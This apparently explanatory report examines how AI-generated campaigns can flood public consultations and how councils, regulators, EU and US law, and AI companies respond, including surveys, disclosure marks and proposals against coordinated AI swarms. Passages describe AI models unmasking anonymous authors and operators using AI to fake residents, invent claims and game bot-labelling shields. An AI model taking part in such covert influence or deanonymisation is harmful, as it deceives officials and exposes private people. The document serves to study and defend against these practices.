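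Anonymity is becoming harder to protect even without identity checks. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote a range of texts, without web access or a list of candidates. It identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from 2020, and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. People who have published little are much safer. Another Claude model was tested on 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it and identified none of the writers. A council therefore couldn't use this method to check who wrote most residents' letters, but someone could use it to expose a prolific local campaigner.

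### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

If officials judge comments only by the information they contain, 10,000 copies of an argument add nothing to the first. US regulators are supposed to work roughly this way. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider relevant comments before they make a rule, but it doesn't require them to follow the majority.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined 12,243 individual requirements in rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 62% of those that drew at least one opposing comment and 68% of those that drew at least one supporting comment, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence that the agency wasn't just counting comments for and against, though a single comment was enough to put a requirement in either group, and some requirements were in both.

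Requirements that five or more people commented on were more likely to change than others (69% against 52%), but among requirements in the same set of rules, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Most changes were to requirements nobody had commented on, so comments were not the only influence.

Comments can still shape the details of a rule. *DOCKET* (2026), which covers 42.3 million comments to US agencies, finds that agencies adopt commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of the provisions they rewrite. Commenters contribute specialist knowledge about a third of the time.

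This approach reduces the reward for sending thousands of similar messages, but it favours people who know which clause to challenge and can explain why. Fan and Yao argue that the inequality arises before an agency reads anything, because some groups lack the resources to find and contest the requirements that affect them. A chatbot could help with that, but when *DOCKET* tested how language models would change a rule, they mostly made the points that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Telling the models to play different people didn't fix this.

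Officials also have to check the facts behind some arguments, such as a claim that the closure would delay ambulances or a story about one delayed ambulance. A campaign can use AI to produce many different claims of this kind, and each takes staff time to investigate.

### Asking a random sample

People choose whether to comment, so weighing their arguments or removing fraudulent comments doesn't show what the public thinks. In a random-sample survey, researchers select the people to ask. An operator could invent 20,000 residents, and none of them would appear in a sample drawn from a reliable list of addresses.

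With 1,000 respondents and an evenly divided public, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and it is nearly the same for a large city as for a whole country. But a count of 20,000 volunteers has no meaningful margin of error, because nobody knows how their views relate to everyone else's.

Surveys can also mislead when supporters and opponents respond at different rates. If a town is evenly split and 12% of supporters respond but only 10% of opponents do, the survey will show about 55% support. Weighting the results by age or education may not correct this. The error is still much smaller than in the licence-plate camera example, where one-sided help with letters turned 30% support into 81% of the mail.

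A survey also records opinions that people may have formed in seconds. To find out what a cross-section of people would conclude after learning more, a citizens' panel brings randomly selected people together to hear evidence and discuss it before they make recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 such members and a chair, recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A panel of 99 is too small to measure public opinion precisely, because the margin of error is about 10 points even if everyone invited takes part. The organisers also choose the experts and the questions, so they can introduce their own slant.

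For the street closure, the council could collect arguments through the consultation and measure support with a survey. It would then have little reason to publish the number of comments on each side.

### Europe's disclosure rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of these duties unchanged. Generative systems on sale before August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub.

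The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission finalised in June, to show that they comply. National authorities will enforce the rules and may interpret them differently.

Article 50 has large exceptions for ordinary writing. Text doesn't have to be marked when AI only helps with standard editing. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't "deployers" under the Act, so a resident who asks a chatbot for help with a letter doesn't have to disclose it.

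These exceptions protect honest users, but they also make the rules less useful for exposing a campaign. Even if every AI-written comment carried a reliable mark, giving the council the perfect detector from the example, four out of five marked comments would still be genuine. Covert operators are also the least likely to comply. The rules will probably do more to help people recognise when they are talking to a chatbot than to help officials find false signatures.

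### American law and company policies

The main US federal rules on public comments are older than language models. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require commenters to prove their identity or agencies to check it. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, but prosecutors first have to find the person responsible. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which gives agencies nonbinding advice on procedure, recommended letting people whose names had been misused ask agencies to remove the comments or make them anonymous.

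A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. Letters to a regulator don't fit that description well, since the regulator isn't voting in an election. Four years after firms faked net neutrality comments, New York's attorney general used broader powers to obtain settlements from them.

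Company rules cover more of this conduct. Meta bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together to mislead people about who is behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit covert influence operations in their usage policies and close the accounts they catch. Companies can enforce these rules across borders and without a court case, but they also decide what counts as a violation and publish only some of the evidence.

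An AI company also controls only its own service. Operators it refuses to help, such as those targeting Sanae Takaichi, can turn to other companies or to open models they run themselves. Bans still make campaigns harder to run, and the companies' reports have supplied much of the public evidence about how these campaigns work.

### The proposals in *Science* and their critics

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary policies will be enough, because fake accounts can increase the activity figures that bring platforms revenue. They propose requiring platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated accounts, with public audits of the results. Platforms that refuse could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. They also propose ending payments for content that coordinated accounts promote and having platforms publish audited figures on bot traffic.

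They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm, and standard tests of how persuasive new AI models are. An international "AI Influence Observatory" of universities, charities and other groups would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

Governments could use such a system to censor opponents. Schroeder and colleagues try to avoid this by focusing on whether accounts are authentic and independent rather than whether their messages are true. This is an advantage over policing content, but someone must still decide when coordination is deceptive. A government that dislikes a protest movement could call the movement's online campaign a swarm. Removing a whole platform from app stores would also silence many lawful users.

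The researchers recognise much of this danger. They warn that officials could enforce badly written rules selectively, and they consider government-backed AI agents that post counterarguments perhaps the riskiest of their suggestions. They would allow these agents only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. These conditions are hardest to guarantee in the countries where abuse is most likely.

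Enforcement is also difficult because the politicians who would pass the rules may benefit from manipulation. Operators, platforms and audiences are often in different countries, and platforms may fear a political backlash if they act. A swarm could also exploit the proposed shields by sending false reports to get real people labelled as bots. It is unclear how much accurate labels would help, because warnings about biased writing assistants failed to reduce the assistants' influence.

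Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination and to have a process for correcting mistakes. They want platforms to give independent researchers access to data, with users' privacy protected. These measures require less government power than the others and would let outsiders measure how often coordination analysis flags real people. Regulators should know that rate before they make the analysis compulsory.
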